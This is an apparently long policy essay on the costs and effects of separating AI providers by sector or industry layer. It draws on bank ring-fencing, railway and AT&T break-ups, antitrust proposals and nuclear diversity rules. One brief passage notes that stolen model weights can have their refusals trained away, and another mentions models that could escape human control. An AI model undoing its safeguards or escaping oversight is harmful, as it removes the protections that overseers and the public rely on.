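A cost to banks is not always a cost to the country. The Treasury expected much of the burden on banks to come from investors losing confidence that the government would rescue a failing bank. Banks would then pay more to borrow, but taxpayers would carry less risk. The Treasury estimated that ring-fencing, together with a rule that pays insured depositors first when a bank fails, would cost the economy £0.4 billion to £1.9 billion a year. It put the benefit at £7.1 billion a year, using the illustrative assumption that the reforms would make crises 10 per cent less likely and 15 per cent less severe. A benefit a little over a quarter of that size would still have covered the highest estimate of the cost.

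The Treasury later revised its forecast to between £1.8 billion and £3.9 billion a year, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC, 2014), which checks such assessments. The banks gave a lower figure, telling the panel behind the Skeoch Review that ring-fencing cost them about £1.5 billion a year. Of this, £0.5 billion went on operations, and the other £1 billion included lost profit from business they had given up and the cost of using capital and liquid assets less efficiently. The panel warned that some of these items were subjective and drew no strong conclusion from the total. But banks that wanted looser rules had little reason to understate their costs, which makes it more credible that the forecast was too high.

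The operational part of the cost is about £570 million a year in today's prices, according to *Appendices to CP10/26* (2026) by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. That is equivalent to about 2.3 per cent of the ring-fenced banks' administrative expenses, which were £24.7 billion in 2025.

The PRA attributes 5 to 10 per cent of the operational cost to the ban on shared services, which it now proposes to delete. It estimates that deleting the ban would save £28 million to £170 million a year, probably towards the lower end. The upper figure depends on a 2013 estimate, which the PRA attributes to the Treasury, that the operational cost could be up to £1.2 billion. That is more than twice the highest figure in the July 2013 assessment. Applying the PRA's method to the July range would give a saving of roughly £10 million to £75 million.

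The government has not published a total for what the 2026 reforms would save. The RPC (2026) noted that the Treasury had given no overall value for the ring-fencing part of its bill. According to City AM's *Natwest and Lloyds to rake in millions from a ring-fencing shakeup*, analysts at the bank RBC estimated that banks would gain about £1.5 billion, or £2.5 billion at most, if the Chancellor did what the banks asked.

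### Cheaper mortgages and fewer company loans

In its 2013 calculation, the Treasury assumed that banks and their customers would change their behaviour in response to the fence only where the rules required it. Chavaz and Elliott (2026), in *Side effects of separating retail and investment banking*, found that they also changed it in other ways, which affected people and companies that the law was not aimed at.

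The incentive came from the difference in cost between retail deposits and money from financial markets, which HM Treasury puts at about 0.7 percentage points. A simplified bank might have £80 billion of mortgages and £20 billion of investment banking assets, funded by £60 billion of deposits and £40 billion from the markets. Before ring-fencing, deposits fund 60 per cent of each business. Afterwards, all the deposits must stay with the mortgages, so they fund 75 per cent of the mortgages and none of the investment banking.

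Ring-fencing has made the mortgages £84 million a year cheaper to fund and the investment bank more expensive to fund by the same amount. The group's total funding cost is unchanged because it has the same deposits as before. The benefit of cheap funding has moved from large companies to mortgage borrowers, which gives the bank a reason to offer more mortgages and fewer loans to large companies.

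In the real banks, deposits' share of funding rose by an average of 18 percentage points inside the ring-fence and fell by 45 points outside it. The rise inside the ring-fence was larger for groups with big investment banks and smaller for groups that were already mostly retail. Chavaz and Elliott used these differences between groups to measure the effect of ring-fencing.

They also needed to rule out other explanations, such as the Brexit referendum and new capital rules, which affected some banks more than others. Their solution was to compare loans that the same bank made in the same month. Banks knew years in advance that the rules would begin in January 2019, so they could work out how much of each loan's life would fall under them. In simplified form, their equation is

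loan outcome = b × (change in deposit funding × share of loan's life after January 2019) + other factors

Suppose a bank offered two mortgages in January 2017, one with its interest rate fixed for two years and one for five. The two-year deal would end just as ring-fencing began, so the share of its term under the new rules is zero. The five-year deal would spend three years under them, so its share is 60 per cent. If ring-fencing made mortgages more attractive to banks, the banks with the largest change in funding should have cut their five-year rates the most relative to their two-year rates. A general increase in a bank's willingness to lend, which Brexit might have caused, would not explain this pattern.

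Banks had some choice about what to put inside the fence. Chavaz and Elliott therefore also predicted each bank's change in funding from its size and sources of income in 2011, before anyone had drafted the law, and got similar results.

An earlier draft, *Separating Retail and Investment Banking* (2021), gives the size of the effects, based on more than four million mortgages and a database of company loans. When the share of a bank's mortgage funding that came from deposits rose by 22 percentage points, the bank cut its mortgage rates by about 0.2 percentage points, saving the borrower about £280 a year on the average mortgage of £140,000. The bank's market share in a given type of mortgage also rose by about 3.3 percentage points.

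Large companies got less credit. Banks often lend to them through syndicated loans, in which several banks each provide part of the money. A bank that lost 11 percentage points of deposit funding outside the fence took part in 15 per cent fewer of these loans and lent 6 per cent less in each. Banks cut lending to foreign companies more heavily, which limited the harm to the UK economy.

Mortgage rates fell slightly more than the funding gap alone would explain. If deposits are 0.7 points cheaper, an extra 22 points of deposit funding should save a bank about 0.15 points, but rates fell by 0.2. The difference may be statistical noise, or the gap may be wider than 0.7 points. Evidence submitted to HM Treasury's review suggested it could be considerably wider.

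Ring-fencing was meant to make large banks safer, but it encouraged smaller banks outside the regime to take more risk to compete with these cheaper mortgages. They cut rates on loans worth more than 90 per cent of the property's value, and made more of them. These loans pay more interest but are riskier, because a small fall in house prices can leave the borrower owing more than the home is worth. In a blog post, *Separating deposit-taking from investment banking*, Chavaz and Elliott estimate that ring-fencing explains about 30 per cent of the growth in such lending by small banks between 2013 and 2019, but only about 10 per cent of the fall in mortgage margins over that period.

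Chavaz and Elliott found that ring-fencing made the mortgage market more concentrated, but Skeoch's panel found no increase. The ring-fenced banks' share was 69.1 per cent at the start of the three years to mid-2020 and 69.0 per cent at the end. The two findings could both be right, because Chavaz and Elliott compared places where the large banks were already strong with places where they were weaker. This comparison can detect upward pressure on concentration even if something else holds the national total steady. The effect in their draft was also very small. A typical difference between districts in exposure to ring-fencing raised the standard index of concentration by about 3 per cent of its usual variation.

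Only five banking groups had to restructure, so the results depend on what a few large companies did. The method also measures only the effect of moving deposits, not the cost of compliance. But it identifies a kind of cost that a regulator would miss by adding up invoices. When the businesses were separated, customers of one lost the benefit of cheap funds that another had brought in.

### When the two sides need each other

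Railways provide better evidence on another cost, losing the savings from running two activities together. Some European countries have put tracks and trains in different companies, while others keep them in one company or group. In *EVES-Rail* (2012), van de Velde, Nash and colleagues compared the costs of these arrangements in Europe and East Asia. Complete separation made no significant difference to costs at average levels of traffic but raised them on busier networks, presumably because trains, timetables and repairs need closer coordination there. They estimated that imposing complete separation across Europe would cost at least €5.8 billion a year. An association of railway companies commissioned the study while campaigning against compulsory separation, so that estimate deserves some caution, but it is plausible that separation costs more on busier networks.

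By this reasoning, separating AI by sector should lose few savings of this kind, because a hospital's AI system rarely needs anything from a bank's, whereas a train uses the track throughout its journey. Separating AI by layer would be more like the railway case, since the companies that design models work constantly with those that supply their chips and data centres.

Sectors would lose scale, and some activities are not worth running on a small scale. After the financial crisis, France required banks with large trading businesses to move proprietary trading and some related activities into separate subsidiaries. According to Skeoch's panel, the banks have since closed all of these subsidiaries because of their costs, their small scale and the loss of the credit standing that a deposit-taking bank had given them. Germany allowed similar subsidiaries for proprietary trading, but no bank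 set one up. Similarly, a law requiring a separate AI model for water supply might leave that sector without one.

### Training one model for each sector

A provider that serves every sector has to train its model only once. If developing a leading model costs T a year, and each of n sectors needs its own, the extra cost is

(n − 1) × T

Suppose a model costs $500 million, in line with the *International AI Safety Report*, and needs replacing every year. Giving each of five sectors its own model, rather than having them share one, would add $2 billion a year.

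The true figure is probably higher. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They projected that if that growth continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. With T at $1 billion, five sectors would pay an extra $4 billion a year.

Skilled staff may be harder to find than money, because few people know how to train a leading model. Five sectors would have to either compete for these people, which would push up wages, or accept less experienced teams. In the models that Cottier and colleagues examined closely, research and development staff already accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost, while energy accounted for at most 6 per cent.

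However, this calculation assumes someone has to train the extra models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several other companies already train their own, so society already pays for much of this duplication in return for competition. A rule that assigned one existing provider to each sector would need no new training at first. The full $4 billion would be spent only if the law required models that nobody would otherwise build, for example because the existing ones shared too much training data.

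Assigning providers to sectors would make it harder for them to pay for the next model, because a provider now spreads the cost of training over customers of every kind. Suppose five equal sectors together support one model that costs $1 billion. If each sector had its own provider and spent no more than before, each provider would have $200 million for its model. With training costs growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, leading companies would have been spending $200 million on a model nearly two years before they spent $1 billion. Better chips and training methods would make up some of the difference, but a sector model would still tend to fall behind any shared model that remained available in other countries.

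Some sectors have less to spend on AI than others, and separation would hurt them most. If banks contributed half of the $1 billion and hospitals a tenth, hospitals would get a billion-dollar model for $100 million. With their own provider, they would have to pay the full $1 billion for a model of the same quality. Money from one sector currently benefits customers in another, as bank deposits did before ring-fencing.

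A sector could avoid most of this cost by adapting an existing model instead of training one from the start. But the theory and experiments suggest that the adapted model would probably keep many of the original's weaknesses.

### Running separate copies of one model

Running the same model on separate computers for each sector costs much less than training a different model for each, because the provider trains only one model. Most of the cost of running a model also depends on how much people use it. If five sectors send a million questions in total, the computers have to answer a million questions whether they are in one data centre or five.

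Separate hosting costs more mainly because each sector needs its own spare capacity. Suppose each of five sectors needs 100 computers on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and the provider plans for two standard deviations above the average. Hosted separately, each sector needs 140 computers, for a total of 700. If the sectors share computers and their busy periods are unrelated, computers that one sector isn't using can serve another. Total demand then averages 500, with a standard deviation of 20 × √5, or about 45, so about 590 computers are enough. Separate hosting therefore needs about 19 per cent more computers.

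Sharing saves less if all five sectors are busy during the same office hours. If their demand always rose and fell together, a shared system would also need 700 computers, so separating it would require no extra capacity. But if a provider now uses idle computers at night to train new models, dividing those computers among sectors could make that harder.

The next table combines this with the training costs. It assumes that a model costs $1 billion a year to train, that serving it to all five sectors from shared computers costs $5 billion a year in total, and that serving costs rise in proportion to the number of computers.

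| Arrangement | Training | Serving | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, shared computers | $1bn | $5bn | $6bn |
| One model, separate computers | $1bn | $5.9bn | $6.9bn |
| Five models, separate computers | $5bn | $5.9bn | $10.9bn |

Compared with running one model on shared computers, using separate computers adds about 16 per cent to the total cost, and training separate models adds a further 67 per cent. Users pay mostly for serving, so heavier use would make separate training a smaller share of the total. If serving cost $50 billion a year instead of $5 billion, the four extra models would add only about 8 per cent. Separate models may therefore become more affordable as AI use grows, provided that training costs do not grow as fast.

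The table leaves out the cost of the staff who would run each copy, test its updates and guard its weights. Bank ring-fencing suggests that these costs could be fairly modest, since its operational costs equal only a few per cent of the protected banks' administrative expenses. But a model, unlike a bank, can be stolen by copying it, and every additional place that stores its weights gives thieves another chance. A single theft would expose the model that all five sectors use.

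Staggered updates would cost even less. The main expense is supporting the old and new versions at the same time, which companies often do already when they move customers to a new model. The bigger drawback is that staggering delays improvements and security fixes.

### General models against specialised ones

Older comparisons suggest that specialised models are often no better than general ones at a sector's language tasks, so a sector that adopts a separate model may not gain performance to offset what it gives up. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, a general model, on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. With carefully designed prompts, it answered 90.2 per cent correctly, compared with 86.5 per cent for Med-PaLM 2, which Google had adapted for medicine. GPT-4 may have been the stronger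 model to begin with, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of specialising.

Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) avoided that problem in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They compared medical language models with the general models they were built from. When given three worked examples, the medical version did better in only 12 per cent of comparisons and significantly worse in 38 per cent. The rest were ties. The extra medical training had added little to what the general versions could already use, and some medical models had apparently lost other abilities.

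In 2023 Bloomberg, which sells financial data, announced BloombergGPT, a language model it had built almost from scratch. About half of the training text was financial. GPT-4 soon did much better at answering questions that required calculations from company reports. Bloomberg had relevant data that few others could match, but this didn't make up for GPT-4's greater scale.

All these models are now old, and exam questions are a poor substitute for treating patients. The results also don't apply to every kind of AI. Systems that forecast electricity demand or look for tumours in scans often use much smaller models trained for that one task. Because these systems are already specialised, a separation law would do them little harm. It would do the most harm where organisations want a general assistant that can read documents, write software and deal with unexpected requests.

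### Settling for the next-best model

If every sector had to use a different provider, only one sector could have the best model. The other sectors' losses would depend on how much worse their models were.

The performance gap between models can be large. Amazon released Ergo, a model with downloadable weights, on 1 December 2026. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65 per cent of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Ergo cost a tenth as much. Amazon designed it to be fast and cheap, so the two models shouldn't be ranked on their test scores alone.

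Whether a sector would be worse off with Ergo depends on the cost of a failure. Suppose Opus costs $1 per task and Ergo costs 10 cents. If every failure costs F dollars to put right, the average total cost of a task is

Opus: 1 + 0.15F

Ergo: 0.10 + 0.35F

The two models have the same total cost when F is $4.50. Below that, Ergo is cheaper overall, even though it fails more than twice as often. A company that sorts routine emails might accept that failure rate. If an engineer has to spend an hour repairing each failure, Ergo costs far more overall.

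The gap also affects whether separation makes joint failures rarer. If the shared model failed as often as Opus and the separate models as often as Ergo, separation would help only if the common-cause share were below 0.43. This figure comes from applying the break-even condition to coding errors, which are much milder than the failures that would disable a sector, so it only illustrates how quickly lower quality can cancel the benefit of variety.

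Gaps in quality between models can change within months. A law that assigned providers to sectors for several years could leave hospitals with a company that had fallen behind. If the law allowed frequent changes instead, hospitals would have to retrain staff and repeat safety tests after each one. Giving each sector two or three providers would reduce the problem, but there are few leading companies. With six providers and five sectors, at most one sector could have a choice. The other four would each depend on a single supplier, which could raise its prices because it faced no competition.

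Regulators would also have to decide which sector got the best model. If sectors bid for it, banks could probably outbid hospitals. If a government gave it to hospitals, banks would have weaker protection against criminals, who could still use any model available to them.

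## Would separation spread out concentrated AI capability?

If a government reserved the best AI model for hospitals, the company behind it would lose its customers in banking and energy, but the model would be as capable as before. Whether separation would make AI less concentrated depends on which kind of concentration is the concern: a company's market share, the number of institutions that depend on the company, or the abilities of a single model.

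### Market share, dependence and capability

Competition authorities usually assess concentration by looking first at market share. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a US policy research group, cites estimates that Anthropic received 40 per cent of foundation-model revenue in 2025, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. The estimates come from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had half the market at the end of 2023. The leading company can therefore change within two years while a few companies still receive most of the revenue.

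Dependence on a supplier is the number of organisations that would have to stop work or accept worse terms if it withdrew. It can be high even when those organisations spend little on the supplier. Security software is a small part of an airline's budget, but CrowdStrike's faulty update disrupted airlines around the world.

Capability is what one model can do, whoever uses it. When the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it was worried about their hacking abilities rather than Anthropic's market share. If Anthropic had supplied only banks, the models would have been just as useful to a hacker who got access.

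The table shows how each way of dividing AI systems would affect the three.

| Dividing line | Market share | Dependence | Capability of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider firm | Could fall across the economy but rise within each sector | Fewer sectors rely on each company, but each may rely on it more | Unchanged at first |
| Model weights | Unchanged if one company supplies every model | Each model serves one sector | Unchanged at first |
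| Hosting and update schedule | Unchanged | Each data centre serves one sector | Unchanged |
| Data and agent connections | Unchanged | Little change | Unchanged, but the model can reach fewer systems |
| Range of tasks | Little change | Little change | Falls only if training removes abilities |
| Layers of the industry | Unchanged within each layer | Model companies must rent their computers | May grow more slowly |

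Limiting a model's tasks does not necessarily limit its capability. A provider can train a bank's model to refuse questions about hacking, but someone who stole the weights could often undo the refusals with a little more training. Removing the underlying capability is harder, because a model that writes good banking software can also find weaknesses in other software.

Separating providers might reduce capability, since each would have less to spend on its next model, but that would not make the best model's abilities more widely available.

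Ramzanali and Rajan also raise the possibility that models will become better than people at improving models, which could turn a company's temporary lead into a lasting one. A sector law would not prevent this, because a provider confined to banking could still use its model to build a better one. A legislator who wanted to prevent it would need rules on what companies may develop, whichever customers they serve.

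### Proposals to break up AI companies

Most proposals would separate AI companies by layer, mainly to reduce market power and financial risk rather than the risk of AI systems failing together. Ramzanali's "Glass-Steagall for AI" is the most detailed. It is part of a plan for Congress to use if heavy spending on AI ends in a financial crash. It would bar companies that develop AI models, or software that uses AI, from owning data centres, chip businesses or cloud computing services. They could still buy computing from the companies that own them.

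The rule would force several large companies to sell businesses or investments:

- Nvidia would sell its stakes in dozens of AI model and application companies.
- Alphabet would probably keep Google's models and sell Google Cloud, along with its chip and data-centre divisions.
- Amazon would split its cloud business, AWS, from its retail business, and AWS could not keep shares in Anthropic or OpenAI.
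- Microsoft would turn its cloud business, Azure, into a separate company.
- OpenAI would leave data-centre ventures such as Stargate and sell its stakes in the chip designer AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave.
- SpaceX would undo its merger with xAI, the maker of Grok, or give up its plan for data centres in space.

The argument for separation is that it could limit financial contagion. A cloud company that owns part of a model company has a reason to keep funding it, and the model company spends much of that money on the cloud company's computers. Ramzanali warns that the largest AI, cloud and chip companies all own parts of each other, so a problem at one could spread quickly to the rest. Without those stakes, a model company would have to raise money from investors who were not also its suppliers.

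The rule would do much less about shared technical failures and could make some of them more likely. Google runs its Gemini models on its own chips in its own data centres. If Google had to sell those data centres, it might rent computers from the same cloud company as its rivals. The rule would also allow rental agreements like the one between Anthropic and SpaceX, and that agreement may explain why Claude and Grok failed on the same morning.

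The proposal's scope would also need refining. Its list of infrastructure that AI companies could not own includes power generation. Read literally, the rule would require an electricity company to sell its power stations if it wrote its own AI software to forecast demand.

Ramzanali considers a stricter version that would separate chips, cloud computing, models and applications from one another, but thinks it may be too early to split models from applications. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, which run on their makers' own models, are an important source of new ideas in the industry. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* is less cautious. Its options include keeping foundation-model companies out of other AI markets, keeping cloud companies out of foundation models, and stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers.

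#### Two proposals in Congress

The proposal closest to a sector rule comes from Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her National AI Charter Act, a framework she published in October but has not introduced as a bill. Every AI company would need a federal charter. It could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and it could not own businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports that when Jayapal was asked on 1 December whether AWS would have to choose between its cloud infrastructure and its AI systems, she said it would.

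This would restrict what an AI company can own but not whom it can serve, so one company could still sell the same model to every sector. The framework also does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a bank that trained its own fraud model would need a charter.

Other parts of the framework deal with capability directly. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal writes that the charter would ban models that could escape human control or help build weapons of mass destruction. Federal inspectors could also order an emergency shutdown. If the model served every sector, that order would be a common cause of failure, as the suspension of Fable 5 was. Separation by sector would make a shutdown less disruptive.

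The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a draft Senate bill on Senator Bernie Sanders's website, would divide the industry differently. It would give any company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue 90 days to separate its AI business from its other businesses. But the draft counts data centres, chips, large models and advanced robotics as AI businesses, so one company could own them all. Ramzanali's rule would let Alphabet keep Gemini with its search engine but not with its cloud business, while the Senate draft would probably do the reverse.

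The draft would also give a public fund half the shares of every large AI company. A seven-member commission would vote those shares and choose directors for each company. The draft bars the commission from coordinating competitors, but one body would still have influence over all of them.

#### The legal argument for separation

The main legal argument for separation is about conflicts of interest. Khan (2019), in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, points out that a dominant online platform often competes with businesses that depend on it, which gives it a reason to treat them badly. US railways once had a similar conflict. A railway that owned a coal mine could charge other mines more to carry their coal. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced or had a stake in.

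*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) applies this reasoning to cloud companies that also sell AI models. They argue that separation is easier to enforce than a duty to treat everyone fairly. A regulator can tell that a cloud company has broken the separation rule if it sells models, whereas proving unfair treatment means examining prices, speeds and contracts.

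Preventing conflicts of interest is a different aim from preventing joint failures, although Khan found that resilience was among the reasons for past separation laws. Narechania and Sitaraman also warn that the failure of a single company or location could affect critical infrastructure. But the railway rule would have prevented conflicts of interest even if every railway had used the same faulty signals. A separation law meant to prevent joint failures would need more detailed rules on what the separated companies may share.

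### Letting companies integrate but making them play fair

Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) argues against banning model developers from selling applications, partly because developers have skills that help them make good ones, especially for writing software. It also cites Mihir Kshirsagar, a lawyer at Princeton University, who argues that if models become cheap and interchangeable, their makers will need income from applications to pay for chips and data centres. A ban might therefore weaken the companies that train the models.

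Brookings also doubts that a model company can do much harm by refusing to serve a competitor if the competitor can switch to another model. Its March 2026 essay rated the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as equally capable bases for coding applications. Startups could also use cheap Chinese models with downloadable weights. Brookings still sees some danger, since all three leading companies might refuse to serve competitors. It discloses that it receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

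Such a refusal has already happened. In May 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, whose coding tool relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose direct access to some Claude models. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic also had its own coding tool to sell. Some frustrated users left Windsurf, although it also offered other companies' models. OpenAI never completed the purchase.

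Ramzanali and Rajan's remedy is a neutrality rule. A company that sells access to its model would have to give similar customers, including its own applications and those it has invested in, the same price, speed and quality. It could still charge more for a better service, or refuse customers who broke the law or created security risks. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) support the same principle in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, and add that model companies should not use customers' data to copy those customers' products.

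A neutrality rule would make dependence less dangerous without reducing it. Suppose 200 hospitals use a triage tool built on one model, and the model's owner decides to launch a competing tool and cut off the toolmaker with five days' notice. The toolmaker would have to switch models and repeat its safety tests in that time, or all 200 hospitals would lose the tool. A neutrality rule would prevent the cutoff. It would not help if the model failed, and it might encourage toolmakers to rely on a single provider because they would no longer fear losing access.

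Narechania and Sitaraman see neutrality as a complement to separation. A cloud company that sells no models of its own has none to favour, but it can still refuse customers or overcharge them.

No such rule seems close to becoming law. Ramzanali and Rajan think an act of Congress would be the most direct route, because a Federal Trade Commission regulation would surely face a court challenge. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires some large platforms to treat other businesses fairly, but the European Commission has decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

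### What earlier break-ups achieved

#### IBM's software

Supporters of separation often cite IBM, which used to include software in the price of its computers. The US government sued IBM in January 1969, and that June the company announced it would sell most software separately. Ramzanali credits this decision with creating the modern software industry.

But IBM did not have to sell any part of its business, and at first it still included the basic operating system with its machines. The decision changed how IBM sold its products, so it is better evidence for a conduct rule than for a break-up. The government sought a break-up but dropped the case after 13 years. It is uncertain how much of the software industry's later growth the decision caused, because computers were becoming cheaper and more common anyway.

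#### The telephone system

The break-up of AT&T in 1984 is a better test, because it divided a company both by layer and by territory. AT&T had provided most local and long-distance telephone service in the United States. In a passage Khan quotes, the court considering the settlement in 1982 described the alternative as a company restrained by neither regulation nor real competition. AT&T kept its long-distance network, its equipment business and most of its research organisation, Bell Labs. Seven new regional companies took over the local networks and had to give AT&T's competitors the same access to them as they gave AT&T.

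In long distance, where customers could now choose a company more easily, AT&T's share of revenue fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to less than half by 1997. Some of this decline might have happened without the break-up, since competitors were already growing. The equal-access rule also helped, which supports Narechania and Sitaraman's view that separation and fair-treatment rules work best together.

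*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that telecommunications patents by US inventors increased by about a fifth after the break-up. The increase came from companies outside the old AT&T group.

Local service changed much less, because the break-up replaced a national monopoly with seven regional ones. A household in Chicago still had only one local telephone company after 1984.

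Those companies later merged. Southwestern Bell, one of the seven, bought three of the others between 1997 and 2006. It also bought AT&T itself and took its name. By 2011 the seven territories belonged mostly to three companies. Regulators had less reason to block these mergers because the regional companies had hardly competed with each other. They would also have less reason to block mergers between AI providers in different sectors.

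The new boundaries created by the break-up could contain some failures. On 15 January 1990, a software fault spread through AT&T's long-distance switches, and about half the calls on its network failed over nine hours. Local calls still worked, and some customers could make long-distance calls through a competitor.

In June and July 1991, Bell Atlantic and Pacific Bell, two of the regional companies, lost service to millions of customers within days of each other. The break-up had given them different owners, and they served opposite sides of the country, but both still relied on faulty signalling software from the same supplier.

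#### Recent court cases

Courts have been reluctant to break up technology companies. In 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to separate Windows from its other software, but an appeals court overturned the order a year later, and the government settled for rules on Microsoft's conduct. In September 2025 another judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, although the court had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The judge instead restricted Google's exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. That November, a third judge ruled that the government had not proved Meta still had a monopoly in social networking, so Meta did not have to sell Instagram or WhatsApp.

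In both 2025 cases, the market changed while the courts were considering it, as chatbots began to compete with search engines and TikTok became a major rival to Meta. AI markets change even faster, so a lawsuit against today's leading AI company might end after another company has overtaken it. Antitrust law would also be a poor tool for separating AI by sector, because a model can create a dangerous shared weakness even if its provider has no illegal monopoly. Separation would almost certainly need new legislation, as it did in banking with the Glass-Steagall Act.

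### One dominant provider in each sector

Separation by sector could reproduce the result of the AT&T break-up in local service. Suppose five sectors of equal size each have ten organisations, and every organisation uses one AI provider. Suppose also that in every sector, today's providers have the market shares that Ramzanali reports. A new law then gives each sector its own provider.

Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

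| | Today's shares in every sector | One provider per sector |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration across the economy | About 2,800 | 2,000 |
| Concentration within each sector | About 2,800 | 10,000 |
| Organisations that use the largest provider | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Share of a sector that uses its largest provider | 40% | 100% |

Each hospital or bank would face a monopoly. A legislator who looked only at the whole economy would still conclude that the law had worked, because the largest provider would have half as many customers and no company could serve every sector.

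If today's largest provider withdrew, four in ten hospitals would lose their AI, and patients could go to the others. With one provider per sector, every hospital could lose its AI at once while banks kept theirs. If every provider were equally likely to withdraw, the law would not change a hospital's chance of losing its AI, but when one hospital lost its AI, the others would be more likely to have lost theirs too.

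Customers would also lose their main defence against a bad supplier, which is switching to another. Brookings' argument that refusals to deal do little harm depends on that option, which hospitals would no longer have. The government would probably have to regulate the provider's prices and require it to serve every hospital fairly, as regulators did with local telephone companies. Punishing the provider would also be difficult, because a health ministry that suspended its hospitals' only provider would have no replacement ready. The Pentagon, by contrast, could turn to other companies when it stopped using Anthropic's models in March 2026.

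Allowing each provider to serve two sectors would avoid some of these problems. Six providers would then have 12 places to fill in five sectors, enough for at least two providers in each. If one provider withdrew, the two sectors it served would rely on their remaining providers, but no sector would lose AI completely. This would work only if the remaining providers had enough computers to take on the extra customers and did not share any fault that had stopped the first.

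## Rules that require diversity or a fallback instead

A second AI provider protects a hospital only if the fault that stops the first provider doesn't also stop the second. Nuclear regulators have dealt with the same problem for decades. Some of their rules require backup equipment to be physically separated from the equipment it backs up, and others require some backups to work differently from the equipment they back up.

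### Separation and diversity in nuclear plants

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks where electrical cables passed through a wall. The flame ignited the foam around the cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. Because cables for main and backup equipment ran close together, one reactor lost all its emergency core-cooling systems. Operators kept the core from overheating by improvising with other pumps.

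The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded with fire rules, called Appendix R, which took effect in 1981. At least one set of shutdown equipment must survive any single fire. Where two sets share an area, a plant can generally protect them in one of these ways:

- put a barrier between them that resists fire for three hours
- keep them at least 20 feet apart with nothing flammable in between, and install fire detectors and automatic fire suppression
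- enclose one set in a one-hour barrier, again with detectors and automatic suppression

A plant that can't do any of these needs another way to shut down the reactor that does not depend on that area.

In February 1983, the automatic shutdown system failed twice in four days at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. The reactor had two circuit breakers, and opening either one would drop the control rods into the core and stop the nuclear reaction. Both times, the system signaled a shutdown and neither breaker opened. Fire walls would not have helped, because the breakers had the same design and the same part had stuck in each. Operators shut the reactor down by hand, the second time after about half a minute. The manual switch worked because it also triggered a different mechanism inside the breakers.

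In 1984, the NRC required plants to install equipment diverse from the main shutdown system, meaning it is unlikely to fail for the same reason. In pressurised-water reactors, the most common type, this equipment must start the backup water supply and stop the turbine if the main system fails. Boiling-water reactors must have a second way to insert the control rods. The requirement covers everything after the sensors, so the two systems can share sensors, and a wrong reading could cause both to fail.

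Software made shared faults harder to rule out, because a plant can run one program on four separate computers and lose them all to one bug. A 1993 policy required plants to assume that this could happen and show that they would still be safe, if necessary by adding a diverse backup. The policy drew complaints that it discouraged plants from replacing ageing equipment. In 2023 the NRC revised it so that plants can use risk estimates to decide how much protection a shared software fault calls for, and can propose measures other than diversity.

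The 1993 approach could be useful for AI because it does not require anyone to know the common-cause share, β. A health regulator could assume that every copy of a model fails on the same day and ask each hospital to show how it would treat its patients.

Engineers treat separation and diversity as different remedies because a fire happens in one place, while a design flaw is present everywhere the design is used.

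| | Same design | Different designs |
|---|---|---|
| Same room | A fire or a design flaw can disable both | A fire can disable both |
| Separate rooms | A design flaw can disable both | Only some other shared cause can, such as a wrong sensor reading |

For AI, a data-centre failure is like the fire, and a flaw in a model's weights is like the part that stuck at Salem.

A 1994 report for the NRC listed six kinds of diversity: design, equipment, function, people, signals and software. Two chatbots from rival companies are built by different people and run different software, but they have much the same basic design and learn from much of the same text. A simple program that checks whether a drug dose is within the normal range would differ from either chatbot in more ways, so it might be a better safeguard for that task than a second chatbot.

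Aircraft makers have used similar methods. The Airbus A320 has two types of flight-control computer, with different processors and separately written software, and either type can keep the aircraft under control. It also has a basic mechanical backup. Boeing's 777 uses three kinds of processor but runs the same control software on all of them. Boeing reportedly dropped a plan to have separate teams write their own versions because the teams asked so many questions about the specification that they were no longer independent. A regulator who explained in detail how every sector's AI model should behave could weaken diversity in the same way.

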